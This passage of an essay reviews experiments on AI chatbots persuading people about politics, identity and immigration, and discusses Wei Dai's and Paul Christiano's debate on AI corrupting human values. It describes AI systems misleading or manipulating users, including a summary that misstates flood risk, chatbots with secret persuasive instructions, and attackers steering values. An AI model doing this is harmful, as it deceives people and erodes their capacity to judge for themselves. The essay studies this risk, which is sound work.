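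Of those who had talked with the imitation opponent, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of the control group. The choice was real, and the conversation was unpleasant enough that people had reason to avoid it. In a separate experiment, people found three minutes with a live opponent about as unpleasant as nearly ten minutes of thinking about death.

A changed belief about opponents could explain the difference. People often overestimate how extreme their political opponents are. In another of the five studies, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican mildly favoured them. Talking with a chatbot for ten minutes made the Democrats' estimates more accurate, and those whose estimates improved most also warmed most toward Republicans. Someone who expects a less hostile conversation has less reason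 to avoid it, even if she has not become more tolerant. In the last study, most of the added warmth had faded within a week.

### Party identity

A person can sign a petition without changing how she sees herself. The political scientists Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler compare being a Democrat or a Republican to belonging to a religion. They think people acquire a party identity early, largely from their families, and keep it even as their opinions of particular politicians change. Other researchers think people choose a party more deliberately and keep reassessing that choice in light of events.

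If people keep reassessing their party, a chatbot that changes enough of their beliefs about the party's record could eventually change their party identity too. If party identity is more like religion, they could accept every criticism of the party and still identify with it, just as a Catholic can be angry with the bishops and remain a Catholic. The sociologists who studied converts would expect a change of friends to affect party identity more than a chatbot's arguments would.

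No experiment on AI persuasion appears to have tested whether a conversation changed participants' own party, religious or national identity. A few experiments measured something related, usually how people felt about a group or whom they counted as a member.

One of them is *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), by a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW. Walter recruited 811 Americans who wanted their government to give Ukraine more or less help than it was giving. They rated their position from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). A chatbot then spent up to six minutes trying to move some of them toward 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. The others discussed the same subject with a chatbot instructed not to change their minds.

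The persuasive chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle than the control chatbot did, although most people in both groups kept their original answer. The effect was still detectable a month later in a survey disguised as an unrelated study, which 70 per cent of participants completed. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the effect, because the control chatbot was also instructed to make people more confident in their views. However, the average gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the control group, and it narrowed by 15 per cent in the group that used the persuasive chatbot.

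People who had talked with the persuasive chatbot moved toward the other side's policy, but their feelings toward opponents hardly changed. They didn't like people with very different opinions any better and were no more likely to think they shared moral values with them, though they did say they understood them better.

In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, the chatbot did make people think that opponents shared more of their moral values. But when participants could divide a dollar with someone from the other side, those who had talked with the chatbot gave no more than those who had talked with a human or read a list of arguments.

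Kim, Seckin and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which feelings changed but policy views did not. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them.

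People who met a member of the other party who agreed with them felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party. People who met a member of their own party who disagreed with them felt 2.3 points cooler toward their party and thought its members stood 5.4 points further from them on the issue. Neither group detectably changed its position. At least a month later, the differences in warmth had disappeared, but people in the second group still saw their party as 3.9 points further from them on the issue.

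This lasting change is in what people believe other members of their party think. It could be a first step toward leaving the party, since it is harder to feel you belong among people who seem to disagree with you. But the researchers asked about party identification only before the conversation, so they can't tell whether it changed.

### Who counts as American

National identity includes a sense of who else belongs to the nation, as well as whether you belong yourself. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) studied how 658 White Americans thought of Latin American immigrants. One chatbot stressed that immigrants and other residents were all Americans, a second said that people could be both American and Latin American, and a third stressed the differences between the two groups. A control chatbot talked about technology.

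The first two chatbots made people less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group (d = −0.32 and −0.29), but neither made them more likely to agree that immigrants were simply Americans like everyone else. The chatbot that stressed differences had no detectable effect. Participants could also leave an email address to hear from organizations that help immigrants. Few did in any group, and Jeboda and colleagues found no detectable increase in sign-ups.

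These results are less secure than those of an ordinary randomized experiment because the researchers excluded people who could not say afterwards what their chatbot had mainly discussed. This removed about a third of those who had heard the shared-identity argument but only 2 per cent of the control group. The people who remained in the shared-identity group may have been more attentive or more receptive to the message.

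Even without this problem, the experiment would not show a change in participants' own identity. If a man decides that his Mexican neighbour is as American as he is, he has changed his idea of who counts as American, but he may be just as proud to be American as he was before the conversation.

### Conversations on the doorstep

Face-to-face conversations can change such feelings for longer. In 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published an experiment on deep canvassing in Miami. In conversations of about ten minutes at voters' doors, canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and connected that memory with the experience of transgender people. The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months.

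The effect of talking with an imitation opponent on warmth had mostly faded within a week, and chatbots instructed to imitate deep canvassing were the least persuasive of the eight kinds tested in Britain. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in topic, length and questions, as well as in who did the talking. But the doorstep result shows that people's feelings about a group can change without months of contact.

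But prejudice is an attitude toward other people, so it can change without changing a person's own group identity. A voter who becomes more sympathetic to transgender people after such a conversation can remain a Republican, a Baptist and a Texan, and may think a good Baptist ought to feel that sympathy. In that case, the canvasser succeeded by appealing to her identity. The petition experiments included a similar strategy, in which the AI encouraged people to see themselves as the kind of person who acts on their values. Those people did report seeing themselves more that way afterwards, but the researchers asked only once, minutes after the AI had encouraged them to.

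### What would count as a change of identity

A convincing experiment would ask people which party or religion they belong to, how strongly they identify with it, and how much it matters to them. It would ask before the conversation and again at least six months later, in a survey with no obvious connection to the first. The label and its importance can change separately. In the Philippine experiment on religious lessons, people were still more likely to call themselves Protestant long after the increase in their religiousness had faded.

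Researchers could also use an open-ended question, because people may choose "environmentalist" from a list without ever thinking of themselves that way. They could ask the nurse, for example, to write down ten things that describe her. If people who had discussed the carbon tax with the persuasive chatbot put "environmentalist" near the top of their lists six months later more often than the control group did, that would be much better evidence of a change in identity than a warmer feeling toward environmentalists.

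Her new identity should then affect views and choices that the chatbot never mentioned, such as what she thinks of flying or whose meetings she attends. It should also survive some discouragement, for instance when an environmental group she supports does something foolish. People who identify with a group tend to defend it or feel embarrassed on its behalf, which someone who only agrees with one of its policies may not do.

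Researchers can study party identity without relying only on surveys. Many American states record which party voters register with, so researchers could, with participants' permission, check whether more people changed their registration after a persuasive conversation than in the control group. Registration is imperfect evidence, since some people join a party only to vote in its primary. But if a voter changed her registration, described her party identity differently and began to take her new party's side on issues she had never discussed with the chatbot, it would be hard to call that only a change of opinion.

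## Whether changed beliefs are enough to redirect a person

People act on their beliefs and values together, so a false belief can lead someone to do the very thing she would most want to avoid, even if her values stay the same. If changed beliefs can redirect a person that far, it may matter little whether AI can also change values, although evidence that it doesn't would reassure anyone who fears that chatbots will change what people care about.

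### The flood barrier

Suppose an official in a river town has money for one of two projects. Over the next ten years, more ambulances would save 30 lives, while a flood barrier would save 200 if there is a severe flood and none if there isn't. Engineers put the chance of a severe flood in that time at 25 per cent, so the barrier would save 50 lives on average (0.25 × 200). The official wants to save as many people as possible, so she should build the barrier.

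She asks an AI model to summarize the engineers' report, and the summary wrongly puts the chance of a flood at 10 per cent. The barrier now seems to save only 0.10 × 200 = 20 lives, so she buys the ambulances. By her own standard this is the worse choice, because it saves an average of 20 fewer lives than the barrier would have. The two projects would be equally good if the chance of a flood were 30 ÷ 200 = 15 per cent, so any figure below that would have changed her decision.

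She would also buy the ambulances if she knew the true risk but had come to care less about people who die in floods, counting each as 0.4 of a person.

| The official | Chance of a flood, as she sees it | Weight of each life saved from a flood | Barrier | Ambulances | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 25% | 1 | 50 | 30 | Barrier |
| Misinformed | 10% | 1 | 20 | 30 | Ambulances |
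| With changed values | 25% | 0.4 | 20 | 30 | Ambulances |

The people who live by the river face the same danger in the last two cases. The example has the same structure as the nurse's view of the carbon tax in the expectancy-value model, except that the result is a decision that affects other people. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The most persuasive AI conversations in the British experiments contained many inaccurate claims, and people were poor at noticing them.

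False beliefs can also redirect people in more extreme ways. In Kruglanski's account of radicalization, a man who already wants to matter can turn to violence after accepting a story about who threatens his people.

But misinformation has limits as a way of controlling someone. If the ambulances would save only 5 lives, the summary would have to put the chance of a flood below 2.5 per cent to change the official's mind, and she would be more likely to check such a low figure. Someone who wanted to keep steering her would also need new falsehoods for later decisions about schools or roads, whereas a change in her values could affect many of those decisions at once.

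### Showing her the true figure

The main reply to this argument is that a misinformed person can recognize her mistake afterwards. If a colleague shows the official the engineers' report, she will redo the sum, get 50 instead of 20, and regret her decision, because she still has the values that make it a mistake.

The official with changed values already knows that the risk is 25 per cent. When she reviews her decision, she counts each flood victim as 0.4 of a person and concludes that she chose well. She would also have a reason to refuse an offer to restore her old values, because with them she would spend the money on what she now considers the worse project.

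The difference between false beliefs and changed values matters little for a single irreversible decision, because learning the truth afterward can't undo the outcome. It matters more over a lifetime of decisions, because a misinformed person may keep discovering her mistakes, while someone whose values have changed may never look for them. But this argument assumes that people can correct their false beliefs and will keep endorsing their new values, and both assumptions can fail.

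### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

Suppose the official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a severe flood, and the flood agency then warns that one is coming. If she thinks the agency gives such warnings in 90 per cent of cases when a flood is coming and in 10 per cent of cases when it isn't, her estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent.

But if a chatbot has persuaded her that the agency wants money for construction and would give the warning 90 per cent of the time either way, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent. She is reasoning correctly from a false belief about the agency. If she comes to distrust engineers, journalists and her colleagues in the same way, none of them can correct her, although her values haven't changed.

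Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, described something like this in the discussion of Paul Christiano's essay *decoupling deliberation from competition*. Several people close to Dai became certain that an American presidential election had been stolen using hacked voting machines and that the army or the Supreme Court would step in. He could not talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had trusted with much of his money, later feared for his life because he was about to get a COVID vaccine.

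Dai told these stories in answer to Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had said he saw little evidence of widespread, permanent decline in how people reason. Dai asked why anyone should expect people to "snap out of" such beliefs eventually. The effects in the conspiracy experiments lasted, which gives Christiano some support, although people who trusted institutions less changed their minds less. Distrust evidently makes correction harder, but nobody has shown how often it prevents it entirely.

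### Values that people give up

People also sometimes reject their own values. A man whose ambition has grown may notice that he hardly knows his children and wish he cared less about his career. He can criticize his ambition because he still values his family. Rokeach's self-confrontation method relied on the same kind of self-dissatisfaction.

The official may similarly still believe in fairness in general after she starts to discount flood victims. If a resident asks why someone who drowns should count for less than someone who has a heart attack, she may have no answer and go back to counting them equally. A person whose values have changed therefore sees nothing to correct only if the change also removed or weakened the other values that conflict with it. Reflection does not guarantee that the official will recover her old values, though, because she might resolve the conflict by caring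 less about fairness.

### Can a belief move anyone by itself?

The comparison between the two officials assumes that beliefs and values are separate, an idea that goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. According to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief moves a person to act only if she also has some desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates this with an antibiotic. Believing that the drug cures an infection does not by itself lead anyone to take it. A patient must also think that she has the infection, and either want to get better or judge that she ought to treat it.

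If Hume was right, a chatbot that only supplies information can direct the desires people already have but cannot create a new terminal value. A man who learns that farm pigs suffer will change what he eats only if he already cares about suffering, or wants something else the change would bring.

Other philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Thomas Scanlon, reject this theory. They think that believing an act is wrong can itself motivate a person to avoid it. Some hold that the belief motivates directly, and others that it first produces a desire. In either case, a chatbot that convinced the man that animal suffering matters for its own sake could change a moral belief and a value together. The view that AI changes only beliefs would then be much less reassuring, unless those beliefs were only factual.

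One argument for the Humean theory is that if beliefs were enough to motivate people, those with the same beliefs would have the same motives. Yet two people can agree that giving to charity is right and only one of them gives. Opponents answer that the person who doesn't give has an incomplete understanding. They can also point out that motives tend to follow moral judgements. Someone who decides that helping a stranger matters more than keeping a promise usually stops wanting to keep the promise and wants to help. Humeans have to explain this reliable shift by a standing desire or a deep feature of human psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Humean theory is probably still the dominant view.

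A separate dispute concerns whether moral views can be true. If they can, some changes of value are learning. A slaveholder who comes to care about the freedom of the people he owns would have discovered something, as the official does when she reads the engineers' report. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that ordinary moral claims are all false because they presuppose moral properties that don't exist. On his view, the slaveholder has not discovered a moral truth, though he may have learned facts about slavery that changed what he wants. Michael Smith and Peter Railton accept both moral truth and Hume's account of motivation, so it is possible to hold that values change through learning without holding that belief alone motivates anyone.

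### When an experience changes the standard

Someone who accepts that values can improve may still be unable to tell from her own point of view whether hers have. L. A. Paul, an American philosopher, raised this problem in her 2014 book on transformative experiences. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats her example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. You cannot learn from a description what it tastes like or how much you will like it. An experience is transformative if it both teaches a person something in this way and changes her core preferences and goals.

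Paul's main example is becoming a parent. A woman who values late nights at work may find after having a child that she would rather be at home. By her old preferences she has lost something important, but by her new ones she has gained something she could not have imagined. Her later approval doesn't settle which standard is better, because she is judging by the standard the experience gave her. A convert to a sect might also be glad of the change and say that outsiders cannot understand it.

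Critics think Paul exaggerates how little people can know in advance. Elizabeth Harman argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives someone evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Amy Kind thinks someone with a good imagination can build up from babysitting to imagining parenthood, so the difficulty is one of degree. If Harman and Kind are right, a person can better predict what a new way of life would be like, but that doesn't settle whether she should judge it by her present preferences or her future ones.

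Transformation can also happen gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a relationship in which no single coffee or dinner changes either person much, but decades together change both deeply. If daily conversation with a chatbot ever changed someone's values this way, there might be no single conversation in which she could have noticed the change and decided against it.

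### Telling corruption from moral learning

One proposed test is to consider what a person would endorse if she knew all the relevant facts and had time to think. Suppose the changed official studied the engineers' report, heard the best arguments on both sides and met people from the riverside streets. If she then went back to counting every life equally, the earlier change would look like corruption. If she still thought the discount was justified, and other well-informed people who had started with different values agreed, that would be some evidence that she had changed by learning.

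Christiano defended a version of this test in the discussion of his essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He thinks the best available guide to what a person really wants is what she would say after an idealized process of reflection. But he accepts that this guide could fail, because the person who emerges might be selfish and have values opposed to those of the person who began. There may even be no process that works for everyone. Another participant pointed out that a person would change her mind about many things on reflection, so an AI that followed the preferences she would then have might make her unhappy now.

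How the change came about also matters. We might ask whether the official would keep her new values after learning that the AI model had secret instructions to favour ambulances. This is easier to test than ideal reflection, since experimenters can reveal a chatbot's instructions and ask people again. But the result would be hard to interpret. In the experiments on biased writing assistants, the shift in participants' attitudes persisted even after researchers told them about the bias. The participants may have agreed with their new opinions on reflection, or they may have been unable to undo the influence.

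Comparing how a person judges the change before and after it happens could help in clear cases. If the official would have welcomed the change beforehand with full information, and still welcomes it afterwards, there is little reason to call it corruption. There is good reason to call it corruption if she would reject it both times. The cases Paul describes are hard because the earlier person objects and the later one approves.

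### Wei Dai's argument

In 2018, Dai argued that AI could corrupt human values even if it were trying to help. He compared human judgement to an image classifier, which can work well on ordinary photographs but fail on an unfamiliar kind of picture, or on one that someone has altered slightly to fool it. People also form their values in a narrow range of situations, so Dai expected their judgements to become unreliable outside it. His example was a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem conscious. Few people would know whether it was wrong to switch the game off, or whether saving a copy first would make a difference.

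A helpful AI could cause such failures by accident. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or entertainment far more addictive than today's video games. Someone might ask it for moral arguments and get one that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Even an AI searching for what people like most could find the options that exploit weaknesses in their judgement.

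Dai also expected people to use AI to change one another's values deliberately. He thought attackers would have an advantage because they can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values. A defender has the much harder task of distinguishing manipulation from useful discussion. Refusing to talk to anyone would keep out manipulation, but it would also end a person's moral development. People who are sure of their values can accept that loss more easily than people who are uncertain and still want to learn.

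Other AI safety researchers mostly agreed the problem was real, but some doubted it was so severe. One reply was that people can reason carefully when their intuitions fail, and that careful reasoning has worked in circumstances very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction. He thought the two may protect people from most human manipulators, but probably not from a much more capable AI. He cited cults as evidence that even human manipulators sometimes succeed.

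Another critic asked how a person's values could be wrong, since there seems to be nothing to compare them with except those values themselves. This is the philosophical dispute about moral truth again. Dai had no full answer, but he argued that some values are more arbitrary than others, and that a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, for example, deserves less respect than one with a deep justification.

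Christiano questioned whether the attacker has an advantage, because he thinks recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. He therefore expects that a defending AI as capable as the attacker's could predict the message's effect and warn the user. Dai replied that this might not work for philosophical arguments, because neither the user nor her AI may know which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth. An attacker could also pick the most persuasive of several natural-sounding messages, none of which would look suspicious alone. Christiano thought a defender would eventually notice that the errors were consistently in the same direction.

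In the essay on deliberation and competition, Christiano suggests that AI systems could compete for money and power on people's behalf and shield them while they work out what they want. He admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into this plan, because people need to talk to one another to think well, but those conversations also expose them to manipulation. Dai still included the problem in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a 2025 list of risks that he thinks deserve wider recognition.

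Dai and Christiano have also guessed, without measurements, how much of the future's potential value could be lost to a broader danger, that people will fail to think well about what to do with the future. Dai guessed more than half. Christiano guessed 10 per cent from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent from harder ones.

Christiano's main worry about the avoidable mistakes is that people will make a poor view permanent. If the misinformed official had instructed an AI to manage the town's money by her current beliefs and accept no later changes, she would regret the decision once she learned the true flood risk, but she could not reverse it. A false belief could then do as much lasting harm as a changed value, so Christiano favours restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible.
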